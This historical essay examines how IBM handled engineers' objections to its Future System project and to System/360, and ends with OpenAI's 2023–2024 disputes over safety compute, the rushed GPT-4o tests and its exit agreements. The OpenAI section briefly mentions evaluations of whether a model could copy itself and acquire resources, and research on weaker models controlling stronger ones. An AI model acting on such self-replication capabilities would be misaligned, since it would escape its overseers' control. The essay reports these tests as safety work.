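In his memo, Sowa proposed that IBM reorganise FS and continue with it, although the memo is now the standard example of engineers telling IBM to stop. He wrote that the project as it stood was like a movie "with a cast of thousands, but no script". He wanted a small group to design the core of the operating system first or, better still, two groups at opposite ends of the country to compete to design it. He also wanted IBM to plan FS together with a set of improved System/370 machines, so that customers could move from one to the other in small steps.

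The memo is also the best evidence that FS had displaced its alternatives. Sowa complained that IBM, while waiting for FS, had cancelled many promising products, some of which would have been ready around 1976. Lynn Wheeler, who worked at an IBM science centre at the time, similarly writes in *List of Archived Posts* that "internal politics were killing off 370 efforts". The lack of another successor to System/370 weakened every objection to FS, because a sceptic would have been asking IBM to give up its only plan for the 1980s.

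People at IBM already knew some of what Sowa wrote. A design review board under Al Scherr was already trying to impose common conventions on Colby's mismatched parts. Sowa put this problem and many others into one document that people throughout the company could read.

In 1974 Sowa's department manager, Howard Krasnow, reported to Conti, whose proposal had lost to Radin's in 1971. Having backed a different design, Conti may have been more willing than most executives to let Sowa's memo circulate. The connection is also a reason to read the memo as the work of a defeated rival, although the success of the IBM 3033 soon bore out its central argument about System/370.

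IBM cancelled FS eleven weeks after the date on Sowa's memo. Sowa claims only that the memo affected developers' attitudes and "probably hastened" the cancellation. It may have had less effect than that. Smotherman describes Evans's decision to extend System/370 as a response to the situation in the autumn of 1974, so Evans may already have been moving in the direction Sowa recommended.

Sowa writes in *Computer Systems* that the memo earned him the lasting enmity of certain managers "who had not yet prepared their alibis". He then switched his research from computer architecture to artificial intelligence because, he says, the remaining work on FS was development rather than research. He does not say that anyone pushed him out.

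### The director's warnings

Case had doubts about FS before Sowa did and was in a better position to stop it. At the end of 1971 he became director of the project, reporting to Ted Climis, who ran programming in Evans's division. Case had never believed in his own schedule, though he did not think the idea foolish. He told the Computer History Museum of his disbelief in the schedule, "I can be faulted for that."

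Case can be faulted over the dates, because they misled the people who had to decide how long IBM could manage without new System/370 machines. He does not say that he told Evans or Opel what he really thought of the dates. He had known from the beginning that the schedule was unrealistic, so people who later protested about it were telling the director something he already knew.

He was then disappointed with progress in every area. He went to both Climis and Evans "a couple of times" and told them the project was not getting there. He asked for "a graceful transition rather than an ungraceful transition" to whatever came next, and offered two or three ideas for it. Both men listened carefully, but neither agreed with him or told him he was wrong. Two weeks later they would tell him they had talked about it "upstairs" and thought IBM still needed to go ahead.

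Case, the project's director, never learned for certain who upstairs had made the decision. He thought it might have been Opel or Vincent Learson, whom he remembered as IBM's chief executive when FS began. Climis and Evans may have passed on his warning in full or softened it. He never got to argue with the decision-makers himself, and nobody answered him on the merits, so his objection counts as ignored under the definitions used here.

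Eventually IBM set up a committee to review FS and recommend what to do. Case considered the committee "two-thirds useless and one-third unnecessary", because it was already clear to him that the project could not continue. But Climis persuaded him to appear before it and do his best to sell FS. Case did, and suspected that this gave him a reputation for ignoring the project's problems.

IBM announced the end of FS on 14 February 1975, at a meeting Case called the "St. Valentine's Day Massacre". IBM offered Case a job under Ralph Gomory, the head of research, with no defined duties and no staff. His interviewer, Burton Grad, suggested that he was in the penalty box, and Case agreed. But he kept his income and stock options, and said he felt IBM was treating him as a "respected and valuable member of the team".

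Grad asked why IBM had not picked him to lead the next project. "Because I just had one chance," Case replied. Grad reminded him that Brooks had been given a second chance after losing an earlier argument. Case doubted that his career would have gone differently if he had told the committee what he believed. By about 1979 he was back in a product division as director of technical operations, and he later became a divisional vice-president. He seems to have been moved to research for leading a failed project rather than for objecting to it, since he had voiced his doubts only in private and had defended FS when it mattered.

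All this comes from Case's own recollection, long after the events. But he volunteered that he had set a false schedule and had argued for a project he no longer believed in, admissions that people trying to protect their reputations tend to leave out. He brought Grad a retrospective presentation he had prepared in 1975. If his warnings appear in it, it would be better evidence than the interview.

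### Why IBM cancelled the project

The people involved gave different reasons for the cancellation, and each tended to name the problem closest to his own work. Case, who had to justify the project, stressed that IBM no longer needed it and that it was no closer to delivery. Sowa, who studied the design, blamed it for being slower than the emulator. Humphrey, who ran a laboratory that had to build machines customers would buy, remembered that Marketing was angry.

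These explanations are compatible. Poor performance gave Marketing a reason to refuse FS, and once System/370 sales recovered, Evans and Opel no longer had a strong reason to insist on it. This is a reconstruction, since no minutes of the review committee are known. Case said he had "no idea" what finally brought others to the conclusion he had reached earlier.

None of the accounts gives an engineer's warning as the main cause of the project's cancellation. The closest thing to an objection that worked was the complaint from marketing, who would have had to sell a slower machine to their own customers. IBM seems to have listened once the problem threatened sales, as one would expect with a feasibility objection, but FS still ran for well over three years.

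### Whether criticism was dangerous

Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris's book *Computer Wars* (1993) gives the harshest judgement of how IBM treated critics. In the passage that Smotherman reproduces, they write that IBM's old candour "died with F/S" because top managers, Opel above all, had staked their standing on the project and reacted defensively. They quote an unnamed former top executive as recalling that during FS, for the first time, "outspoken criticism became politically dangerous".

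That comes from one anonymous witness, speaking many years after the event. Ferguson and Morris, both computer industry consultants, were also making a larger argument that IBM might be finished as a force in the industry. The Christian Science Monitor's *As IBM Faltered, `the Slide Shows Grew Slicker'*, a 1993 review of their book, summarises their view that office politics and polished presentations had displaced technical judgement at the company. FS was a convenient starting point for their account of that decline.

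Sowa partly supports the account in *Computer Wars*. He writes in *Computer Systems* that people who tried to change the project's course got a reputation as "not team players", and that by 1974 most were afraid to ask "career-killing questions" in public. But his page refers readers to Smotherman's, which includes the passage from *Computer Wars*, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

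The words "for the first time" are almost certainly wrong, because IBM had punished inconvenient technical advice before FS began. In 1967 Amdahl was working on ACS, an earlier IBM project to build a very fast computer, and repeatedly argued that it should be compatible with System/360. According to Smotherman, the project then excluded him from its daily activities.

These accounts also name no one whom IBM demoted or dismissed for criticising FS. Case took his doubts to Evans more than once and kept his job until the project ended. Sowa made enemies but went on with his research. Conti, who had backed the rival design, retired in 1991 as a senior vice-president. People who kept quiet out of fear would have left no memos, so the lack of known victims does not prove that the fear was groundless. Many employees probably believed by 1974 that open criticism would hurt them, but the evidence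 that it did is thin and does not establish that IBM suppressed objections to FS in the sense used here.

### IBM's formal routes for dissent

IBM was known for having formal ways to disagree. Under nonconcurrence, a manager could refuse to agree to a plan that would affect their unit, and the dispute then went to a more senior manager. The Open Door policy let any employee take a complaint past their own manager, in principle as far as the chief executive. Speak Up let employees submit written questions or complaints and receive written answers.

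Wheeler describes using the last of these in *2025 Newsgroup Postings* (2025). Some years after being told, in an episode involving Amdahl, to say goodbye to career, promotions and raises, Wheeler wrote a Speak Up complaint about being underpaid. The head of human resources replied in writing that a detailed review had found the pay to be exactly right. Wheeler returned the correspondence, adding that IBM was offering graduates, whom Wheeler was helping to interview, starting salaries a third above Wheeler's own. Wheeler got no written reply but received a 33 percent raise a few weeks later.

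In this case the channel did require a senior manager to reply, although the first reply only repeated the company's position. Wheeler made progress after producing a figure that anyone in human resources could check. The dispute concerned one person's salary, which IBM could correct cheaply, and it doesn't show how IBM would have handled a Speak Up letter against a project that top management backed.

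It is not known whether anyone used these routes against FS. Case, Humphrey and Sowa do not mention doing so in their accounts of the project. Marketing's escalation resembles a nonconcurrence, but Humphrey did not call it one. Case could in principle have used the Open Door to find out who was upstairs, though his talks with Climis and Evans sound like ordinary conversations with his superiors. Bitsavers, an online archive of old computer documents, lists seven papers from FS and related studies, dated 1970 to 1973, and none of their titles suggests dissent. But a few confidential papers that happened to survive are a poor sample, and a formal objection would have been easier to lose than most documents.

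Nonconcurrence might well have worked badly for FS even if managers had tried it. A manager has to know what a plan will do to his unit before he can refuse it, and few people were allowed to see enough of FS to judge. A laboratory that opposed the project also risked its own budget, because FS was, as Humphrey told Booch, "where all the money went".

### Four failures in handling doubt

Evans asked Humphrey only whether IBM could build a higher-level machine, which was too narrow a question for the person most likely to give him a useful answer. He had asked McPherson's group about both feasibility and benefits, but that group was mostly people who already liked the idea. If Evans had also asked Humphrey whether he would build the machine, he would have heard at least one doubt before IBM committed itself. Humphrey could have volunteered that doubt, but someone who reports to a division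 president on a defined question has an easy excuse for leaving the rest out.

Secrecy then kept most engineers from forming a view of the whole system. IBM numbered the copies of FS papers and forbade people to reproduce them, as the title pages of its *FS Sensor Base Objectives and Strategy* (1973) show, and it split the hardware description into separately controlled parts. Sowa wrote that the declared aim was "to prevent anyone from understanding the whole system", and that IBM had achieved it. IBM had reason to fear competitors, Amdahl in particular, but Sowa argued that nobody could copy something as large as Colby from a set of manuals, just as a thief can take a bicycle from a street corner but not the Empire State Building. Under these rules, an engineer could show that his own component was late or slow, but not that the system would fail, because for all he knew another team had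 solved the problem.

When people did object, they were often told the decision but not the reasons for it. Case's superiors told him that IBM still needed to go ahead, but not why. If Evans had said that IBM's revenue would fall without FS, Case could have pointed to the recovery in System/370 orders and asked whether that was still true. Without a reason to answer, he could only repeat his warning. The reviewers of 1974 did get a reason, the schedule, and Case was the person best placed to tell everyone how weak that reason was.

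Finally, Climis made Case, the project's best-informed doubter, its advocate. Giving an unpopular project a capable defender has some merit, and courts do the same for defendants, but a court knows that the lawyer is doing a job. Case thought the committee had mistaken his advocacy for his real opinion. The committee's work ended in the decision he privately wanted, so the pretence probably did little damage to IBM. But the members heard a sales pitch from the one witness who could have told them when he had concluded that FS was failing, whom he had told, and what he had proposed instead.

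## System/360, an earlier IBM gamble that succeeded despite objections

Evans, Learson and Opel, who backed FS in the 1970s, had all helped push System/360 through against strong opposition a decade earlier. That line of computers replaced nearly everything IBM sold and made the company far richer. Some of the objections to it were as well argued as Sowa's objections to FS, so FS alone is a poor guide to how often IBM should have listened to its sceptics.

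### The dispute over the 8000 series

By 1961 IBM sold several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. A customer who outgrew a machine often had to rewrite its software and replace its printers and tape drives. IBM's large-computer division in Poughkeepsie, New York, planned to replace its own products with a new 8000 series, and Brooks led the design.

Brooks presented the plan to IBM's executives in January 1961. Most of them liked it, but Learson, who oversaw both of IBM's computer divisions, looked gloomier as the day went on. He promptly replaced Brooks's boss with Evans, who had been running computer development at the rival laboratory in Endicott. Evans wrote in his memoir, *The Genesis of the Mainframe*, that Learson told him to build the 8000 series if it was right and otherwise to do whatever was right.

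Brooks had a strong case for the 8000 series, as he explained in Booch's *Oral History of Fred Brooks* (2007). IBM's large computers had reached the limit of the memory they could address, customers wanted more, and competitors were taking business. The first 8000 machine was already running as an engineering model, and IBM could have announced it within months. The series would also have supported remote terminals, opening up new uses in banking and elsewhere. Evans wanted to wait for a new kind of circuit two or three years away, and Brooks doubted that IBM could keep its customers until then.

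Evans objected that the 8000 machines were incompatible even with each other. Brooks thought customers could recompile their programs, but Evans did not believe this would work well enough. Evans also argued that IBM was spending most of its development money on ever more kinds of processor, which left little for disks, printers and software. He wanted a single line of computers, from small to large, for the whole company.

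Brooks and Evans fought for months. IBM's Corporate Management Committee sided with Brooks in March and with Evans in May. In April, Learson replaced Evans's superior, Charles DeCarlo, who supported Brooks, with Haddad, who supported Evans. Brooks had two hearings at the top of the company, and Evans had explained his reasons to him over dinner, so IBM overruled his objection rather than ignoring it. But the second hearing was less balanced than the first, because Learson had removed one of Brooks's main allies.

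"He was right and I was wrong," Brooks told Booch about Evans. One reason was pricing. The 8000 series would have used the same memory as an existing IBM computer, and IBM made a profit of perhaps 85 to 95 percent on that memory. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the memory cost $10 to make and sold for $100, and the new processor cost $30 to make. If IBM priced the whole system at twice its cost, it would charge $80, which is less than the price of the memory alone, so the processor would need a price of minus $20. By Brooks's account, Evans was right partly for a reason that neither man understood when the argument began.

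### Haanstra and the 1401

Evans also needed the support of the Endicott division, whose small 1401 computer was selling in record numbers. John Haanstra, the division's head of engineering and soon its president, had little reason to want it replaced. Late in 1961 Learson therefore made him chairman of SPREAD, a task force to plan the new line. Evans admitted in Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360* that the task force's real purpose was "to get John Haanstra's name on the line".

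The task force recommended five processors that would all run the same programs. It also said that none of them would be compatible with the computers IBM already sold. Learson heard the report in January 1962, concluded that nobody had offered a better plan, and told the developers to go ahead.

Haanstra secretly kept a faster version of the 1401, the 1401S, in development. Late in 1963, Honeywell announced a cheap computer with software that could translate 1401 programs. According to Boyer's *The 360 Revolution*, an IBM anniversary booklet, IBM's sales offices reported losing 196 customers within two months. In January 1964, three months before IBM was due to announce System/360, Haanstra proposed selling the 1401S instead of the Model 30, the small System/360 computer his division was supposed to build.

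The 1401S would have run existing programs five or six times as fast as the 1401, and Brooks remembered the price as the same. System/360 had nothing similar, because an attempt to translate old programs automatically had failed. Evans thought his project was doomed. Without the large sales he expected from the Model 30, sales of the other models could not have covered the cost of the new circuits.

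Brooks flew to Endicott, where three engineers spent the night on microcode that would make the Model 30 behave like a 1401. They worked out in full the operations that made up most of a typical job, and calculated from these that the Model 30 would run 1401 programs four times as fast as the 1401 did. Customers could keep their old programs and convert them one at a time. Opel, speaking for the sales force, backed this, and IBM dropped the 1401S. Haanstra had been right that 1401 customers had no easy way to move to System/360, and his challenge forced Brooks's team to find one.

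### Which objections proved right

In 1962 IBM estimated the cost of developing and manufacturing System/360 at $675 million. Boyer puts the actual cost at about $5 billion, roughly twice IBM's revenue for 1962. Engineering took about $750 million of that, and most of the rest went on factories, equipment and computers that IBM rented out. Some of the increase therefore came from the system's success, since IBM had to pay to build rental machines long before customers had paid for them. But in the spring of 1966 the company was in danger of missing its payroll and sold $370 million of stock.

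The worst overrun was in the main operating system, OS/360. Thomas Watson Jr., IBM's chairman, later recalled that the software was one of the risks that had worried managers from the start. Boyer puts the early cost estimate at $30 to $40 million, while the website History of Computer Communications reports that the task force allowed $125 million for programming. Boyer puts the final bill at $500 million, four times the higher estimate. According to conference notes by General Electric (1969), IBM's Casper Scalzi said that the operating system far exceeded its target of 300,000 instructions. IBM delivered a first version in the spring of 1965, but Brooks did not consider its speed respectable until November, and his successors were still working on its performance in 1966.

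The manager of the OS/360 architecture group wanted his group to write the system's specification. He warned Brooks that giving the job to another group would not make the software any earlier or cheaper, and that his own group would get it right. Brooks, whom Evans had overruled three years before, gave the job to the programming manager anyway. The architecture manager turned out to be right, and Brooks later called his own decision a "multimillion dollar mistake".

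Brooks's fear of a gap in IBM's products also came true. Evans kept the older computers going with upgrades, but in 1963 IBM grew by only 7 percent while demand for computers rose by more than 15 percent. The sales chief wrote to the product divisions, "Help, I'm being slaughtered." Brooks was still wrong to think that the 8000 series was the better choice, although nobody can know how it would have sold.

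IBM's strategic planners warned against putting "all the eggs in one basket". If customers rejected the design, IBM would lose everywhere at once, and even if they accepted it, one superior competitor could threaten the whole company. The warning was sound, and the success of System/360 does not refute it, because a gamble that succeeds could still have failed.

Other critics appear to have been wrong. John Backus, who had led the development of the programming language FORTRAN, and other researchers attacked the method System/360 used to find data in memory because they believed it would make programs slower. The method expressed each location as a short distance from a starting point, which kept instructions small. Evans points out that the critics offered no alternative and that the method was still in use more than thirty years later. He was defending his own project, but the method's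 long use supports him.

IBM's clearest technical mistake was to reject MIT researchers' advice to include what is now called virtual memory. The hardware would automatically move data between memory and disk so that many people could share one computer. Humphrey recalls in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 6* that IBM "flat out refused", and that Amdahl argued larger memories would make virtual memory unnecessary. MIT bought computers from General Electric instead, and other major customers considered doing the same. IBM then put Humphrey in charge of a response, and his team designed a modified System/360 over a long weekend. Evans later insisted on virtual memory for System/370 against the advice of his own planners. IBM acted on MIT's objection once important customers were prepared to leave, much as marketing's complaint later counted against FS.

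### What became of the objectors

After Evans won in May 1961, he took the Poughkeepsie managers to a hotel in Saratoga Springs to reorganise their work. Brooks went to make sure his staff got decent jobs, and expected to return to the research division. To his "utter amazement", Evans offered him leadership of the new line. Brooks hesitated and asked Haddad, who said he had never known anybody to regret working for Evans.

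Evans had a practical motive, because Brooks was the most capable leader available and the Poughkeepsie engineers were in chaos after losing their project. Brooks later called Evans one of the four great bosses of his life. In 1963 Brooks accepted a university post, but he stayed at IBM for an extra year at Watson's request to help rescue OS/360. He and Evans received the National Medal of Technology in 1985.

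IBM did not treat everyone who disagreed this well. It removed Haanstra as president of his division within about a month of his challenge. Evans writes that IBM did so because Haanstra had gone back on a plan he had committed to, and a secret rival product does go further than an objection. But Boyer, following the historian Emerson Pugh, writes that the dismissal sent a "silent message" that IBM would judge every manager by his commitment to System/360. A manager with honest doubts would have had good reason to keep quiet, as people said of FS ten years later.

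Less than a year later, Watson put Haanstra in charge of IBM's new worldwide engineering division. Haanstra held that job for two years. Evans then took him into his own division, and Haanstra later left for General Electric. Evans writes that one mistake did not end a career in Watson's IBM, although Case said he got only one chance after FS. Evans lost his own post in January 1965, while System/360 orders were coming in rapidly, partly because Watson thought he had neglected the older products.

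IBM dealt most harshly with an objection at its factory in East Fishkill, New York, which made the new circuits. The factory produced 28 million modules in 1965, and IBM asked its manager to double that in 1966. He refused, and IBM replaced him with someone who agreed. By the end of 1965 more than a quarter of the output was failing inspection, which delayed computer deliveries by two to four months. The first manager was right that rushing was dangerous, but the factory produced 90 million modules in 1966, far more than he had thought possible.

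### What managers could have known at the time

Judging each project at its start, a cautious manager would have had little reason to prefer System/360 to FS. In January 1962 IBM had just cancelled a series with a running model in favour of one that existed only on paper. The new computers could not run customers' existing programs, and their circuits were still in development. FS looked much the same when it started in 1971. The evidence that distinguishes the two projects appeared only after work on each had begun.

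In March 1962 Brooks's group estimated the speed and cost of its first System/360 design and found that it suited large machines but not small ones. The group scrapped the design and held an internal competition, in which two teams independently arrived at essentially the same better solution. Brooks planned to tell management that the line needed two or three designs if no single one worked. By early 1964 IBM was releasing the machines to its factories, although some of the equipment at the April announcement was made of wood. FS, by contrast, had no finished machine after more than three years.

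System/360 was as incompatible with older computers as FS was, until engineers found a way to emulate them. Customers could then switch without rewriting their programs, and Evans recalls that most ran their old programs in emulation for several years. This gave them a reason to buy System/360. On FS, the emulator ran far faster than the machine's own instructions, so customers had a reason not to convert their programs.

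Managers can find out sooner whether an objection is right if it is specific. Haanstra named a product, a speed and a price, so Brooks knew exactly what he had to match. Sowa's memo on FS was just as specific, but it came three years into the project, and no reply to it is known. Case's earlier warnings were more general and harder to test.

Parts of System/360 were late, but IBM delivered a small operating system on schedule in February 1965 and shipped the first computer that April. By the end of 1966, customers had between seven and eight thousand machines. A manager could see the remaining work shrinking, whereas the FS announcement got no closer.

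The earlier success may also have made executives slower to act on such signs. Evans, Learson and Opel had seen a project survive a missing operating system, a cash shortage and the doubts of excellent engineers. Case had been Brooks's deputy on OS/360. No known document shows that any of them reasoned this way about FS, but people who had succeeded once by persisting could easily have mistaken the failure of FS for another temporary setback.

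### Why a list of failures is misleading

Almost any large project has critics, but few people look for their warnings unless the project fails. A list of failed projects whose critics were ignored therefore leaves out the cases in which the critics were wrong.

Suppose 100 companies each start a bet-the-company programme, and 20 of the programmes fail. All these numbers are invented.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total | Share that failed |
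|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers gave a serious warning | 18 | 60 | 78 | 23% |
| No serious warning | 2 | 20 | 22 | 9% |
| All programmes | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Engineers warned of trouble in 78 of the programmes, and only 18 of those failed, or 23 percent. A warning should therefore have raised a manager's estimate of the risk of failure only slightly, from 20 to 23 percent. A book about the 20 failures would report that engineers had warned of trouble in 18 of them, or 90 percent, and readers might wrongly conclude that such warnings are nearly always right.

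Some warnings are better evidence than others. Suppose that after two years, 12 of the failing programmes and 8 of the successful ones still faced a specific objection that nobody had answered. Of those 20 programmes, 60 percent failed. A manager whose programme faced such an objection would have a much stronger reason to stop, or at least to demand an answer. Nobody has collected the real figures for IBM, and two famous projects are not enough to estimate them. System/360 is also a selected case, because people remember it for succeeding.

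A manager can also be right to continue a programme even if a critic has judged its risk correctly. If success would earn a company $5 billion and failure would cost it $5 billion, a programme with a 23 percent chance of failure has an expected gain of 0.77 × 5 − 0.23 × 5 = $2.7 billion. A company that could survive the loss might reasonably accept those odds. But this calculation includes only the company's own money, and it would need another term if failure could also injure people outside the company.

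## OpenAI's safety team, hurried tests and silence agreements, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the kind of technology it was working on, AI much smarter than humans, could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Over the following year, some of its employees concluded that the company was not acting as if it believed this. They objected that it kept computing power from safety researchers, rushed the tests of a new model and threatened the savings of former employees who criticised it. OpenAI has since withdrawn the threat and revised its testing policy, and many of the people involved have left.

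### The pledge of 20 percent

The warning about extinction comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a 5 July post announcing a new research team. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They had four years to work out how to keep such a system under human control. OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on the problem, spread over those four years.

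The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was smaller than a promise of a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then (an invented figure), it had to devote 20 units to the problem by July 2027. It could provide 5 units a year, or 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. If it had secured 1,000 units by 2027, the promised 20 would be only 2 percent of them.

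Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that leaders repeatedly refused its requests for the chips that train and run AI models. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said OpenAI never told the team which schedule applied. In April 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

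Such a small share was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI could still have made up the difference before July 2027. But computing power that arrived only in the fourth year would have been of little use to a team that had four years to solve the problem.

OpenAI says in its defence that it never meant the pledge for one team alone. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked whether the company would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise. Altman, the chief executive, then described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

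The original post partly supports Altman, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the computing power to aligning superintelligence and described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate work. Under Altman's version, OpenAI can count that work too, which makes the promise much easier to keep.

### The board and Sam Altman

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, then publicly regretted it once employees rebelled. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never resumed work. The team had lost the only member influential enough to win an argument about chips. Another source told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the beginning, so the board dispute may only have made it worse.

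At the time, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Later evidence shows that safety was part of the dispute. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in 2026 that Sutskever had sent other directors about seventy pages of memos. According to a summary of their article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the memos alleged that Altman had deceived the board about internal safety protocols.

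In the spring of 2026, Murati testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. According to AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee. She checked with Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model for review. NeuronFeed reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before the committee had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that release among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

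These complaints concern whether executives told the truth about safety reviews and carried them out. None is a warning that a particular model was dangerous. The dismissal was also not a decision about safety alone. The directors had heard complaints about Altman's management, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati's testimony was largely about Altman telling different people opposite things. An outside investigation of the affair produced no written report. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether Altman had misled colleagues about safety.

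### Leike's resignation

Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts on 17 May 2024. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he added that OpenAI was "long overdue" in getting serious about AI as capable as people. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change its culture (Goldman 2024).

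OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, which relied more on rigorously testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. This was a real argument about how to make AI safe, but it did not quite answer Leike, whose team had wanted the chips for experiments. In December 2023 the team had published an experiment on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

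Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that the reorganisation might have merit because it placed safety researchers among their colleagues instead of keeping them apart, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

On the available evidence, OpenAI ignored the team's requests more than it overruled them, because nobody has reported what reasons McGrew gave. An email from him explaining his reasons would change that conclusion. There is also no sign that OpenAI punished Leike, who left by choice. It is impossible to say whether more computing power in 2023 would have brought the problem closer to a solution. The departures continued. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance division in April, estimated that the number of staff working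 on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

### One week to test GPT-4o

Four days before Leike's posts, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images. The launch was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy for detecting catastrophic risks before release. The policy covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting on their own. If a model scored "high" on any of them, OpenAI could not release it until safeguards brought the score down to "medium".

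In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to meet a May launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. Employees complained about the haste at the time, although they expected the model to pass. William Saunders, an engineer who had resigned in February, had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product launches, so the problem may not have started with GPT-4o.

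A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough but agreed that the timing was "squeezed". In April he had warned Murati and other leaders that time would be short, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful.

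The fallback is the best point in OpenAI's favour. A safety test is useful only if its result can change what a company does, and here a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI released. The fallback also makes the party less damning, since OpenAI would have had something to launch either way. OpenAI's case is weaker on timing, because the preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to study them.

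OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, describes testing that extended beyond the last week. More than 100 outside testers tested successive versions between early March and late June, and OpenAI ran catastrophic-risk evaluations throughout development, with a final sweep before launch. It also held back some audio and video features for further work. But METR and Apollo Research, two outside evaluators, tested the model for dangerous independent behaviour only after OpenAI had released the text version.

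The results were reassuring. GPT-4o solved 19 percent of high-school-level hacking exercises and 1 percent of professional-level ones, and in 100 trials it never completed the tasks involved in copying itself and acquiring resources. It scored "low" in every category except persuasion, where it scored a borderline "medium" because its text was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured.

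The employees were therefore right that the process was rushed and that the model would pass. Nothing suggests that a second week would have changed the scores. But the model was nowhere near dangerous in most categories, so its tests give little idea of how a hurried team would have handled a borderline case. More time also would not have filled the gaps in the policy itself. Early users wrote to GPT-4o in language that suggested emotional attachment, such as "This is our last day together". This risk fell outside the four categories, and OpenAI said it would study it further.

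If the preparedness team's account is correct, leaders overruled the concern about time by answering it with a plan and going ahead. It is not clear whether anyone gave that answer to the employees who had complained. Those who spoke to the Post feared retaliation, but the newspaper did not report any.

Politicians then made the story sound worse than it was. In a letter to Altman, Republican senator Grassley (2024) wrote that the Post had quoted several employees "admitting" that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from the preparedness team's representative, who had said, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]."

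### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, which employees normally regard as theirs once it has "vested". On the day of Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that former employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement or broke it after signing. In a passage reproduced by Willison, a software developer and blogger, Piper wrote that the agreement banned them from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the ban existed.

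A few days later Vox published documents showing how this worked in practice. The formal limit for signing was 60 days, but in two cases the paperwork expired after seven. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that OpenAI was doing things "by the book". Another refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their equity for cash.

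Altman apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told employees that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a letter that made the threat in plain language, and in April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave OpenAI the power to carry it out. Altman may have been telling the truth, since chief executives do sign documents they have not read closely. Whether he knew matters much more for judging him than for judging the policy, which staff were enforcing in emails that spring.

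The threat of losing equity could deter criticism even if, as OpenAI said, the company had never cancelled any. If a former employee with $2 million in vested equity thought there was a 5 percent chance that the company would act on its threat (both figures are invented), one critical post would have an expected cost of $100,000 for her. Some of Kahn's sources on the computing shortage asked for anonymity because they feared losing equity, so the agreements were holding back testimony about a safety dispute at the time.

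This was suppression, even though OpenAI aimed it at criticism in general rather than at any one warning. When departing employees objected, the staff who handled departures responded with a deadline for signing. OpenAI reacted faster to publicity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that executives faced questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) notes one exception, for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

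OpenAI was less clear about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it did not expect this to change. When the senators asked it to give up the power to exclude critics, it replied only that it had never cancelled vested equity.

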